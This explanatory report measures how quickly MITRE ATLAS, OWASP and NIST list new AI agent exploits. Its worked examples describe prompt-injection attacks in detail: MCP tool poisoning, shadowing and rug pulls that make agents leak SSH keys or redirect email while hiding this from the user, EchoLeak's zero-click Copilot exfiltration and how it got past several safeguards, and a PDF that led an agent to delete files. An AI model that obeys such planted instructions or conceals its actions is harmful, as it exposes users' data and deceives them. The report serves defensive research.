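# How long AI security taxonomies take to include newly observed agent exploits

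## What the taxonomies record and how the lag is measured

AI security taxonomies are public lists that name and classify ways of attacking AI systems. Security teams use them to decide what to test and to describe attacks in terms other teams will recognise. The best-known come from three bodies: OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security; MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works mostly for the US government; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute. Usually, a researcher publishes a demonstration of a new attack or an investigator finds an intrusion that used it, and one of the three bodies adds an entry weeks or months later. The lag is the number of days from that publication or discovery to the new entry.

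The lag is the difference between two dates, but each date can be chosen in more than one way. For the same attack and the same taxonomy, the lag can be five months, seven weeks or negative, depending on which dates are used.

### Agents and the text they read

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for instance by reading files, sending email or running code. Zenity, a company that sells security software for agents and has contributed entries to MITRE's taxonomy, treats this ability to act as the critical difference between agents and earlier AI models. Besides producing bad text, as a hijacked chatbot can, a hijacked agent can use whatever permissions its owner gave it.

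Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one run of text, and cannot reliably distinguish commands from content. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the model's input, and indirect when it arrives in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes an indirect case from October 2024, in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer planted hidden instructions in a PDF. When a user asked Anthropic's computer-use agent to work with the file, the agent read text stating that it was in a safe test environment and instructing it to run a scrambled command. The agent ran the command, which deleted the user's file system.

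Agents also read text that their users seldom look at. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI models to external tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools with a description of each, and the model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to call and how. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or a "rules file", sits in a software project and tells a coding agent how to behave there. Attackers can put their own instructions in both tool descriptions and instruction files. An exploit class is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism, whatever product they hit. Poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned instruction files are two such classes, and a third is data theft from workplace assistants without the user clicking anything.

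### Lists of risks, techniques and terms

OWASP publishes ranked lists of ten risks, including one for applications built on large language models and a newer one for agents. OWASP (2025) describes the agent list as a peer-reviewed framework to which more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed. Because a list has only ten entries, each has to cover a broad risk, so a new exploit may well be added as an example under an existing entry and never get its own.

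MITRE's list is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, together with mitigations. According to the project's description, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the layout follows ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS is a matrix in which each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, such as obtaining passwords. Each column lists the techniques for achieving that goal, and some techniques are divided into sub-techniques.

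ATLAS also holds case studies, each of which breaks one attack into steps and attaches a technique to each step. One covers an attack on MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to write Python code for maths problems. The attacker explored the application with ordinary prompts, tested whether injected instructions would get through, and found that the application would execute code of the attacker's choosing. A further prompt made it print its environment variables, which included the key to its GPT-3 account. ATLAS files the theft of the key under the tactic Credential Access. Each case study is labelled "exercise" if researchers carried out the attack or "incident" if real attackers did.

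ATLAS version 5.0.0, released in September 2025, contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Since then, every technique has also had a maturity grade. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research setting, a "demonstrated" technique as one that has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" technique as one that a real attacker has used in an incident. ATLAS can therefore list a technique before anyone has misused it, which complicates measuring the lag.

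NIST's reference report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) defines terms for attacks and mitigations and gives guidance on the mitigations and their limits. It classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST adds new attacks when it publishes a new edition, so in practice an attack's entry date is the date of that edition.

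A taxonomy entry describes an attack or a risk, whether or not any product is at fault. None of these entries is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which identifies one flaw in one product. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) names a type of software weakness that can occur in many products, such as SQL injection, in which a program passes untrusted text to a database as a command.

An incident at Amazon left both kinds of record. On 13 July 2025 an intruder got malicious code into the repository for the Amazon Q extension, an AI coding assistant for the editor VS Code, and four days later the code went out to users in version 1.84.0. It would have launched an AI agent with instructions to wipe the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped it from running. Amazon withdrew the version and published a clean one, and the flaw received the number CVE-2025-8217. The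 CVE no longer matters to users who have updated, but the method could still work against another product. ATLAS lists it as a general technique, Deploy AI Agent, and also has a case study of the incident.

Other attacks never qualify for a CVE. Researchers at Lumia Security extracted login tokens from the memory of the desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which would let an attacker impersonate the user and read or alter conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft said the attack did not cross a security boundary that merits a CVE. MITRE still made it a case study, under the researchers' name for it, AIKatz. CVE dates therefore cannot replace taxonomy dates, even though they are easier to look up.

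### Choosing a start and an end

The formula is short:

lag = end date − start date, in days.

The public demonstration of an exploit is a fairer starting point for judging taxonomy maintainers than the earliest possible one, the day a researcher privately reports it to the vendor. Maintainers can hardly list an attack that nobody has told them about, so counting from the private report would add the time the vendor took to write a fix to their delay. Outsiders also often never learn the date of the private report.

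The first real misuse matters more to victims. It can come before publication, as when investigators uncover an intrusion that has been running for months, or long afterwards, or it may never happen. In July 2026 ATLAS added a sub-technique for tools that deliberately return poisoned responses, and graded it "feasible". That low a grade means ATLAS had no real incident on file, so a lag measured from first misuse would have no start date.

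The end date also depends on what counts as inclusion. The broadest standard is met if the taxonomy already has a general category that covers the exploit without naming it. A case study is more specific, but it documents one attack and need not name the method. A named entry describes the exploit class itself, and a sub-entry may later describe it more exactly. MITRE created the ATLAS technique AI Agent Tool Poisoning on 30 March 2026 and the sub-technique for poisoned definitions and instructions on 31 July 2026, so the measured lag for poisoned tool descriptions is 123 days longer if the sub-technique sets the end date.

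The most useful dates for comparing taxonomy bodies are those of the first public account of an exploit class and its named entry. Both are public, and the named entry is the first thing a defender could find by looking up the attack. Broad coverage is also worth recording, because a general category would still have given a defender some guidance.

### A worked example: SesameOp

SesameOp is malware that received commands and returned their output through an OpenAI service, as Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) explains. Once installed on a machine, it used an account key stored in its configuration to contact the OpenAI Assistants API, which developers use to create and manage AI assistants. It retrieved the list of assistants in the account and read each one's description field. SLEEP meant that it should wait, and Payload meant that a command was ready. It then fetched the command from a message,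 deleted the message from the account, decrypted the command and ran it on the victim's machine. It encrypted the output, posted it as a new message and created an assistant with the description Result to signal to the attackers that the output was ready. On the network, this activity looked like ordinary traffic to OpenAI.

Microsoft reports that the SesameOp malware used none of OpenAI's model-execution features, so no model took part in the attack. It classes the attack as a misuse of built-in capabilities, with no vulnerability or misconfiguration. SesameOp is therefore a poor example of an attack on an agent, although Zenity, which helped write the ATLAS case study, presents it as a repurposing of agent infrastructure. It is still useful for measuring the lag because its dates are unusually well documented.

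Microsoft's incident responders discovered the malware in July 2025, and Microsoft published its account on 3 November 2025. MITRE created a technique for the method, AI Service API, and a case study of the incident on 24 December 2025, 51 days after Microsoft's account. The case study dates the activity to July 2025, about five months before the entry. But July is when responders found the malware, and the intruders had already been inside the network for several months. Nobody has published the date they first used the OpenAI channel, so the lag from first misuse is at least five months and perhaps much longer.

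ATLAS also had broad coverage well before any of this. Its Command and Control tactic, which covers attackers communicating with systems they have compromised, dates from 11 April 2024.

| Start of the clock | Broad coverage (Command and Control, 11 April 2024) | Technique and case study created (24 December 2025) | Earliest possible release (1 January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, July 2025 | −446 to −476 days | 146 to 176 days | at least 154 days |
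| Publication by Microsoft, 3 November 2025 | −571 days | 51 days | at least 59 days |

The last column is there because Zenity places both entries in the first ATLAS update of 2026. If that is right, neither entry was in a public release on 24 December.

The measured lag also depends on how broadly the exploit class is defined. On 30 June 2026, ATLAS added a separate technique for malware that relays its commands through an AI service's web page, which doesn't require an API key. The lag would end in December 2025 for hidden command channels in AI services generally, but six months later for the web-page variant.

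### Where the dates mislead

Other techniques besides SesameOp also had a gap between creation and release. Four that Zenity lists in the same 2026 update, including AI Agent Clickbait, have a creation date of 25 November 2025, at least 37 days before the update could have appeared. The gap was probably much smaller for AI Agent Tool Poisoning. Ecosyste.ms logged an upload to ATLAS's public data repository at 03:21 UTC on 31 March 2026, just after that technique's creation date, though the log does not list what the upload contained. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases, which should keep the gap to a few weeks.

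Release labels are not much more reliable. ATLAS's own page dates version 5.0.0, which added agent techniques from the collaboration with Zenity, to September 2025, while Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates the Zenity update to October. OWASP's "2026" list for agents came out on 9 December 2025. The header of ATLAS's July 2026 data file gives 27 May 2026 as the last-modified date, but the file contains entries created on 31 July. The reliable but slower method is to search the old versions in the repository for the first one that contains the entry. Ecosyste.ms counted 29 tagged versions there by early April 2026.

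Some dates in ATLAS look exact but are accurate only to the month or year. The AIKatz case study is dated 1 January 2025 in ATLAS's file, and a second field marks that date as accurate only to the year. A program that ignores the second field and subtracts this date from the creation date, 7 November 2025, will report a lag of 310 days, but the true lag could be anything from 0 to 310 days. The entry for LAMEHUG, malware that used a language model to write its commands, is dated 3 June 2025 and marked as accurate only to the month, although according to the entry's text, Ukrainian authorities reported the malware in July. A lag with a month-level start date should be reported as a range about 30 days wide, like the July figures for SesameOp.

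Negative lags are valid, but broad coverage and named entries need separate columns because their lags should not be averaged together. SesameOp's lag of −571 days means that a suitable general category existed about 19 months before Microsoft's account. Averaging this with the 51 days to the named entry gives −260 days, which would wrongly suggest that ATLAS had described the attack more than eight months in advance.

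Exploits with no taxonomy entry are a more serious problem. They have no end date, so averages leave them out and understate the lag. Suppose three of four exploits entered a taxonomy after 50, 100 and 150 days, and the fourth is still missing after 500. The mean of the three known lags is 100 days. If the fourth is counted at its 500 days so far, the mean is at least 200 and still rising. The HiddenLayer attack on Anthropic's agent was missing from ATLAS until 30 January 2026, when its case study appeared in the data 463 days after the attack's date. An average of ATLAS's lags taken a month earlier would have left it out. It is hard to say how many such attacks are still missing. When Trend Micro announced a case study of its own, it wrote that ATLAS had accepted only 31 since 2020, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks were never submitted or how many MITRE rejected.

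Merged entries lose their original dates. In early 2026, ATLAS had a technique called Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0104), which Vectra AI lists among the additions in version 5.4.0 of February 2026. The July 2026 file omits that number, skipping from AML.T0103, created on 28 January, to AML.T0105, created on 30 January. It does include AI Agent Tools (AML.T0115.002), created on 31 July 2026 under a new parent technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts.

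The old text survives in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, which keeps copies of ATLAS definitions. The old entry, *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, opens with the same sentence as the new sub-technique, gives the same examples of places where attackers publish such tools, and cites the same two references. The new entry does not refer to the old one, so the merger is an inference, but the matching text strongly supports it. ATLAS's numbers do not run strictly in date order, so late January is the likely but not certain creation date of the lost entry. If that date is right, someone reading only the current file would date ATLAS's coverage of published poisoned tools about six months too late.

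The same thing seems to have happened to an older technique. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* keeps an entry numbered AML.T0058, but AML.T0115.001, also created on 31 July 2026, covers the same technique. ATLAS now uses the new number for a step in its case study of PoisonGPT, a doctored language model that researchers uploaded to the model library Hugging Face in 2023. Going by the dates in the file, the researchers used the technique three years before ATLAS described it.

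An entry's meaning can also change while its creation date stays the same, which can make the date too early. Another D3FEND copy has an earlier wording of MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, a technique created on 30 March 2026. That wording covers compromising benign tools already built into the agent's environment. The July file also includes tools that were malicious when first published, but still gives 30 March as the creation date. For an attack that uses such a tool, that date may be up to four months too early. By contrast, the date on AML.T0115.002 is about six months too late for the entry it replaced.

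## Poisoned tool descriptions in MCP servers

The earliest known public account of poisoned tool descriptions is Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, who build security tools for agents there, published it on 1 April 2025, about four months after MCP came out. They named the method a tool poisoning attack and demonstrated it on Cursor, a popular coding agent. OWASP had an entry for tool poisoning in a beta list within 348 days of publication, and MITRE created an ATLAS technique for it after 363 days. NIST appears to have no entry for it.

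### How the attack works

An MCP client is the program the user works in, such as Cursor or Claude Desktop. It gives the model access to tools from one or more MCP servers. Despite the name, a server is usually a program that runs on the user's own computer (Willison, 2025, *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*).

When a client connects to a server, it loads each tool's description and inputs into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The user normally sees a much shorter version, sometimes little more than the tool's name. An attacker can therefore hide instructions to the model in a tool's description without the user seeing them.

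The demonstration tool from Invariant Labs adds two numbers and takes a third input, a piece of text labelled as a side note. Its description starts with an accurate line about addition, followed by instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer before using the tool and pass their contents as the side note, on the pretext that the tool will otherwise fail. One file is Cursor's MCP configuration, which often contains credentials for other MCP servers. The other is the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other machines. The description also includes instructions to distract the user with an explanation of the mathematics of addition and not to mention the files.

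The user then asks for a sum. The agent reads both files, calls the addition tool with their contents in the third input, and gets the correct sum. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified summary, and the SSH key was not visible even in the expanded view.

The tool's code can be almost entirely harmless. In the original example, the function only returns the sum and never uses the side note. If the attacker runs the server remotely, the call delivers the secrets, so the code doesn't have to steal them. If the server runs on the victim's machine, something has to send the data out, and Willison's simplified version adds a line of code to do this. A reviewer who checks only the code might catch the local version, but would find only an unused input in the remote one.

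### Shadowing and rug pulls

In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. Invariant Labs demonstrated this by connecting Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The addition tool's description included a false claim that, to prevent a problem with proxies, all email had to go to a particular address, with the real recipient written in the body. When the user asked the agent to email a different recipient, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead.

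The attack can work even if the agent never calls the malicious tool. The descriptions of all connected tools are in the model's context, so any one of them can affect how the model uses the others. A list of the tools that had run would contain only the trusted email tool, and the only sign of the attack would be the wrong address in that tool's inputs.

A rug pull is a malicious change to a tool after the user has approved it. Some clients ask for approval when the user installs a tool, but the server can supply a different description later. Invariant Labs compares this to a known problem with PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where an attacker can upload a package and later add harmful code to it.

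A second demonstration, which Willison described on 9 April 2025, combined the two methods. Invariant Labs simulated a user whose agent was connected to a WhatsApp server and to a malicious server with a tool that returned a fact of the day. The malicious server later replaced that tool's description with one that redirected outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attached the user's message history after a long run of spaces. Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, so the stolen history was off-screen when the user confirmed the message.

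Invariant Labs recommended that clients show tool descriptions clearly and mark which parts the model can see. It also recommended stricter limits on data passing between servers and pinning each tool with a checksum, a short code computed from the tool's description. A checksum would catch a rug pull, because the code stops matching when the description changes, but it would not catch a description that was already poisoned when the user approved it.

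### Earlier warnings

No known warning about poisoned MCP descriptions predates 1 April 2025. Willison's review credits tool poisoning to Invariant Labs and discusses one other article, which Elena Cross had published a few days before the review. Cross described shadowing and rug pulls, such as a tool that looks safe on day one and has rerouted the user's API keys by day seven. Her article seems unlikely to have come out before the notification, but if it did, the start date would move by only a few days.

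More general warnings are much older. Willison notes that by April 2025, people had known about prompt injection for more than two and a half years. The MCP specification also recommended that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients make clear which tools the model can use. Willison urged developers to treat these recommendations as requirements.

Whether the attack needed its own entry is debatable. Invariant Labs itself calls tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. Willison argues that the weakness appears whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text, so it isn't inherent to MCP. The WhatsApp server could be vulnerable even with no malicious server connected, because an attacker could put similar instructions in an ordinary message.

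If that argument is right, the existing categories were enough and the lag is negative. *MCP Tool Poisoning*, a training page from the security company SecDim, classifies the attack this way. It lists two risks from OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, Prompt Injection and Supply Chain, and two CWEs, for improper input validation and for including functionality from an untrusted source.

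The best reason for a separate entry is that the attack needs different defences. A filter on incoming messages does not check tool descriptions that the client has already loaded, so defenders need another measure, such as a checksum on descriptions. The general prompt injection category also helps only if a defender recognises descriptions as untrusted text. According to Invariant Labs, MCP's security model was based on the assumption that they were trustworthy, so a defender could have understood prompt injection and still not have checked them.

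### postmark-mcp

The first known malicious MCP server used in a real attack was postmark-mcp, in September 2025. Companies use Postmark to send marketing emails and automated messages to customers. Postmark had an MCP server but had not registered the name postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to MITRE's case study, an attacker registered the name and published legitimate copies of the server under it. Once the package had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released version 1.0.16. This version blind-copied the attacker on every email the tool sent, exposing customers' private information.

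The postmark-mcp attack was a rug pull in which the attacker changed the tool's code, not its description. An agent that used the tool as intended would leak every email, even though the model followed no malicious instructions. MITRE therefore places the poisoning step under Implementation, a sub-technique for malicious code in tools. A client that displayed the full description and alerted the user to every change in it would not have caught the attack.

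As of July 2026, MITRE graded Implementation as "realized" but the sub-technique for poisoned descriptions only as "demonstrated". ATLAS therefore listed no real attack through a poisoned description 16 months after the disclosure. The lag from first misuse can't be measured for this class because it has no start date, and using September 2025 as that date would be a mistake.

ATLAS gives only the month of the postmark-mcp incident, so the lag is a range. MITRE created the case study on 31 March 2026, 182 to 211 days after the incident, and Implementation on 31 July, 304 to 333 days after.

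### How ATLAS covered the attack

ATLAS covered parts of the attack before it covered the poisoned description. According to MITRE's change list, the autumn 2025 update added a sub-technique for discovering an agent's tool definitions, but none for altering them. It also added Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, which covers the last step of the first Invariant Labs demonstration, where the agent sends out the secrets as an input to a tool. Zenity listed sending emails, editing documents and updating customer records as variants of this technique.

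The next entry, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, has a confusingly similar name. MITRE created it on 25 November 2025, 238 days after the disclosure. Zenity describes the technique as placing malicious content where an agent will pick it up. The tool itself isn't malicious and returns whatever it finds. MITRE's current text explicitly distinguishes this from poisoned tool descriptions, but that explanation is from a July 2026 revision. Anyone who searched ATLAS for tool poisoning in early 2026 could easily have picked the wrong technique.

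The earliest entry in the current file that names poisoned tools is Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002), which MITRE created on 30 January 2026, 304 days after the disclosure. It belongs to the technique User Execution and covers a victim's agent invoking the tool. The current text mentions poisoned definitions, but MITRE revised it in July, so the January version may have been less specific.

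MITRE added three relevant entries on 30 March 2026, 363 days after the disclosure:

- AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) covers the poisoning itself.
- AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) covers a harmless component that turns malicious in an update.
- AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005) covers tools as a way into a victim's supply chain.

The older wording of AML.T0110 in MITRE's D3FEND mentions changes to a tool's "parameters or descriptions", so the entry probably covered poisoned descriptions from the start, and 363 days is the best single figure for ATLAS's delay. On a strict reading, though, that wording covers only tools that are changed, and the addition tool from Invariant Labs was malicious from the beginning. It would then fit only the entry as revised on 31 July, 486 days after the disclosure.

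MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* technique is broader than the variant from Invariant Labs because it also covers models and datasets. The D3FEND copy of the entry describes an attacker who pushes out a malicious update. Whoever runs a remote MCP server can change a tool description without the user installing anything, so a defender who watches only for package updates would miss that version of the attack. The D3FEND copy also mentions *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, which suggests that this technique, now missing from the file, was still in ATLAS when MITRE wrote the rug-pull entry.

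Shadowing took the longest to be included, at 486 days, compared with 363 for rug pulls, which Invariant Labs disclosed on the same day. Shadowing is not in the old wording of AML.T0110 but appears in the sub-technique Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000), which MITRE created on 31 July 2026 with a reference to the Invariant Labs notification. The sub-technique covers any fixed text that explains a tool to the model, including parameter names, examples and the instruction files of agent "skills" (packages that add abilities to an agent). MITRE also notes that a poisoned tool can influence the agent without being called.

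The case study of the Invariant Labs demonstration, AML.CS0054, dates from 31 March 2026, 364 days after the disclosure. It divides the attack into eleven steps, from writing the malicious prompt to exposing the user's data. At least six of those steps now use techniques or sub-techniques that MITRE created after the disclosure. One of these, Definition and Instructions, didn't exist when MITRE wrote the case study, so MITRE must have relabelled that step later. In April 2025, an analyst using ATLAS would have had to describe much of the attack with more general labels.

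MITRE did not add MCP attacks in the order in which researchers published them. A demonstration against the MCP server of Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, was dated 19 June 2025, 79 days after the Invariant Labs disclosure, but its case study appeared 144 days before the one for Invariant Labs. On 26 January 2026 a researcher published a poisoned skill for the personal assistant ClawdBot, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The hidden prompt made the assistant contact the researcher's server, and the researcher used that access only to warn the users. MITRE had a case study 11 days later, so by then it could record this kind of attack quickly, but it did not add the Invariant Labs demonstration until the end of March.

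### OWASP's entries and the gap at NIST

OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications already provided broad coverage at the time of the disclosure, through its Prompt Injection and Supply Chain risks. OWASP published its list of ten risks for agents on 9 December 2025, 252 days after the disclosure. That list also counts as broad coverage here because none of its risks is limited to poisoned tool descriptions.

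The named entry is MCP03:2025, Tool Poisoning, the third risk in a separate OWASP list, the MCP Top 10. OWASP's short definition describes an adversary compromising the tools or plugins a model depends on, or their outputs, to manipulate the model with malicious or misleading context. The definition doesn't mention tool descriptions, and it includes poisoned outputs, which reach the model's context by a different route. But Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide for Azure cloud customers, does apply the entry to descriptions. Its example is a tool called DocSummarizer, which summarises documents as promised while a hidden instruction in its metadata makes the model extract email addresses and send them to an outside site.

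Two other entries in the same list are easy to misread. Shadow MCP Servers, the ninth risk, covers servers that employees set up without approval, not tool shadowing. Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads, the sixth, covers any malicious text that reaches the model. A poisoned description could reasonably fall under either the third or the sixth risk, so two teams using the list may count the same attack differently.

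The launch date of the MCP Top 10 is uncertain. It was in beta by 15 March 2026, when Dumbris (2026), in *The OWASP MCP Top 10*, described it as filling a gap in the guidance for agent tools. The lag to the named entry is therefore at most 348 days. The "2025" in the entry's number suggests an earlier date, and a launch by the end of that year would make the lag at most 274 days. But the year in a label is weak evidence, because OWASP labelled its December 2025 list for agents "2026".

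The list was still in beta on 22 November 2026, 600 days after the disclosure. OWASP plans a final release after pilot testing, followed by periodic updates. Counting only finished lists would leave this entry without an end date. The beta is public and already includes a number and definition for tool poisoning, so it makes more sense to count it and mark it as a beta.

The community section of OWASP's site also has a page on the attack, called MCP Tool Poisoning. MITRE cites the page in the sub-technique it created on 31 July 2026, so the page appeared at most 486 days after the disclosure, and possibly much earlier.

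Defenders could also have found the attack in OWASP's practical guides. Elevate's *OWASP Gen AI Security Project*, a consultancy's summary of a guide to third-party MCP servers, lists tool poisoning among the threats. FlowHunt's *MCP Server Security*, which was online by late April 2026, puts it first among six vulnerabilities from OWASP guidance and defines it as a tool description with hidden instructions for the model. This definition is closer to the original attack than the short one in the MCP Top 10. The table leaves out the guides because they give advice on how to use or build servers.

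NIST appears not to have named the attack in any publication as of 5 December 2026, 613 days after the disclosure. Its AI 100-2 report covers indirect prompt injection, which broadly includes poisoned descriptions. The table therefore gives the lag to a named NIST entry as a minimum.

### Dates and lags

All lags run from 1 April 2025. ATLAS dates are creation dates.

| Taxonomy and entry | Date | Broad coverage (days) | Named entry (days) |
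|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS: AI Supply Chain Compromise | 13 May 2021 | −1,419 | – |
| ATLAS: Poisoned AI Agent Tool, covering invocation | 30 January 2026 | – | 304 |
| ATLAS: AI Agent Tool Poisoning | 30 March 2026 | – | 363 |
| ATLAS: AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | 30 March 2026 | – | 363 |
| ATLAS: Invariant Labs case study | 31 March 2026 | – | 364 (case study only) |
| ATLAS: Definition and Instructions, including shadowing | 31 July 2026 | – | 486 |
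| OWASP: Prompt Injection and Supply Chain, 2025 list | before 1 April 2025 | negative | – |
| OWASP: list of ten risks for agents | 9 December 2025 | 252 | – |
| OWASP: MCP03 Tool Poisoning (beta) | by 15 March 2026 | – | at most 348 |
| OWASP: MCP Tool Poisoning page | by 31 July 2026 | – | at most 486 |
| NIST: indirect prompt injection in AI 100-2 | before 1 April 2025 | negative | – |
| NIST: entry naming the attack | none found by 5 December 2026 | – | more than 613 |

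## Data theft from workplace assistants without a click

EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could use it to steal a company's data by sending a single email. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, published it on 11 June 2025. MITRE had created an ATLAS entry for the technique that gets the data out 57 days earlier, but it did not add a case study of EchoLeak until 384 days after publication.

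A researcher had used the same step against Google's Bard assistant and published it by 4 November 2023, at least 528 days before MITRE created the technique. The technique therefore looks early only when compared with EchoLeak.

### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks a question, a search system looks for relevant text in the company's data and adds what it finds to the model's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' own account of the attack, lists the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats among the places searched. Anyone can add text to this data by emailing an employee, even though only employees can use Copilot.

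The attacker's email contains instructions for the model. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and its search retrieves the email along with the company's documents. Following the instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loads images automatically, so it requests that address, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

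"Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The employee still has to use Copilot, and its search has to pick up the email. To make that more likely, Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on common workplace topics, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each one.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the safeguards that should have stopped the attack. Microsoft ran a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the email got through because it read like a request to its human recipient. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so Aim Labs routed the data through it. The email also included an instruction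 never to mention it, which kept it out of the sources Copilot showed the employee.

### Report, fix and publication

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had started work on a fix by April and fully deployed it in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the same months for the report and the finished patch. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Publication came 131 to 161 days after the private report.

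The website of Cato Networks, which now runs the lab, gives Ravia's article an earlier date, 31 May 2025. If the article was public then, every lag measured from EchoLeak would be 11 days longer. But Infosecurity Magazine dates the researchers' report to 11 June, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the vulnerability record, shows that the CVE was published the same day. The 31 May date may be when someone wrote or uploaded the text.

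The CVE record classifies the flaw as CWE-74, a general category for injection weaknesses, so defenders had a product identifier and a broad category from the first day. The record lists no known exploitation, and Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, so the lag can be measured only from publication.

### Older attacks with the same parts

On the day EchoLeak was published, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. ATLAS has case studies of three earlier attacks that together contain most of EchoLeak's parts.

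The oldest is the attack on Bard, described in *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on Embrace The Red, a security researcher's blog. Google had recently given Bard access to users' Drive, Docs and Gmail. The researcher put instructions in a Google Doc. When the user brought the document into a conversation, Bard answered with an image whose address contained the first 20 words of that conversation, and the browser loaded the image without a click. Google allowed images only from approved domains, most of them its own, so the researcher ran the receiving script on a Google service. EchoLeak used Teams in the same way.

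MITRE ATLAS dates the Bard attack to 23 November 2023 and marks the date as accurate to the day, but the post describing the attack is older. The post mentions that Google confirmed its fix on 19 October, and Willison (2023) linked to it on 4 November, so it must have come out between those dates. The ATLAS date is therefore 19 to 35 days too late.

Embrace The Red mentions earlier, simpler versions of the Bard attack against Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude. Bard is still a reasonable starting point for measuring the lag for theft from workplace assistants, because Willison describes the attack as the first reported against Bard's new access to personal documents. Counting from the simpler chatbot attacks would give a longer lag.

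Zenity's demonstration of 8 August 2024 used the same entry point as EchoLeak, an email sent to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user. The email contained instructions for Copilot to cite only that email and ignore all other files. The aim was to hijack a financial transaction by giving the user false information, so no data had to leave the company.

The attack on Slack AI, an assistant for workplace chat, dates from 20 August 2024. The security company PromptArmor posted instructions in a public channel. When another user asked Slack AI a question, the search retrieved the post, and the assistant replied with a link whose address contained a secret key from a private channel. The link's text was an invitation to log in again. The theft worked only if the user clicked the link, while an image like the one in the Bard attack would not have required a click.

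Ravia argues that EchoLeak was new because earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious document or strongly limited what the attacker could take. This describes the Bard demonstration fairly but fits the Slack attack less well, because Slack's search found the malicious post by itself and the stolen key was valuable. The Slack attack did need a click, however. EchoLeak was new in that it combined elements of earlier attacks and got them past several safeguards at once.

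Reddy and Gujral go further and write that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed real-world breaches. The distinction is weak because EchoLeak has no confirmed breaches either, and the Bard researcher had taken data out of a working Google product about 19 months earlier.

### The technique came first

The ATLAS technique is LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), which MITRE created on 15 April 2025. In this technique, a model hides private information from the user in its response, and the application sends that information out when it displays the response. MITRE gives the example of an image with secrets in its address and notes that the user doesn't need to click anything. This entry publicly described EchoLeak's last step while Microsoft was still working on the fix.

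There is no sign that MITRE knew about EchoLeak. A likelier source is the Bard attack, which used an image in the same format. MITRE added it as a case study a week later, on 22 April. The Bard case was a backfill, an attack added long after it was published. ATLAS was ahead of EchoLeak in 2025 because MITRE was still working through attacks from 2023.

MITRE's case study of EchoLeak has twelve steps. At least five use techniques that MITRE had listed by 16 April 2025, including disguising the prompt and planting text in a RAG database. An analyst could therefore have used the taxonomy to describe much of EchoLeak on the day it came out, which was not possible for poisoned tool descriptions. The delivery step was harder to classify. MITRE now lists it under Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, which mentions email as a route, but it added that technique on 29 October 2025, 140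 days after EchoLeak was published.

MITRE files the EchoLeak injection under AML.T0051.002, although ATLAS's sub-technique for indirect prompt injection is AML.T0051.001. A search for cases under the indirect label would therefore miss EchoLeak, a well-known indirect injection from 2025. MITRE's choice is understandable, because the instructions sat in a mailbox and took effect only when the employee asked a question. MITRE uses the same number for an attack on Google's Gemini in which instructions from a calendar invitation took effect only after the user wrote something like "Thanks".

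### The case studies came later

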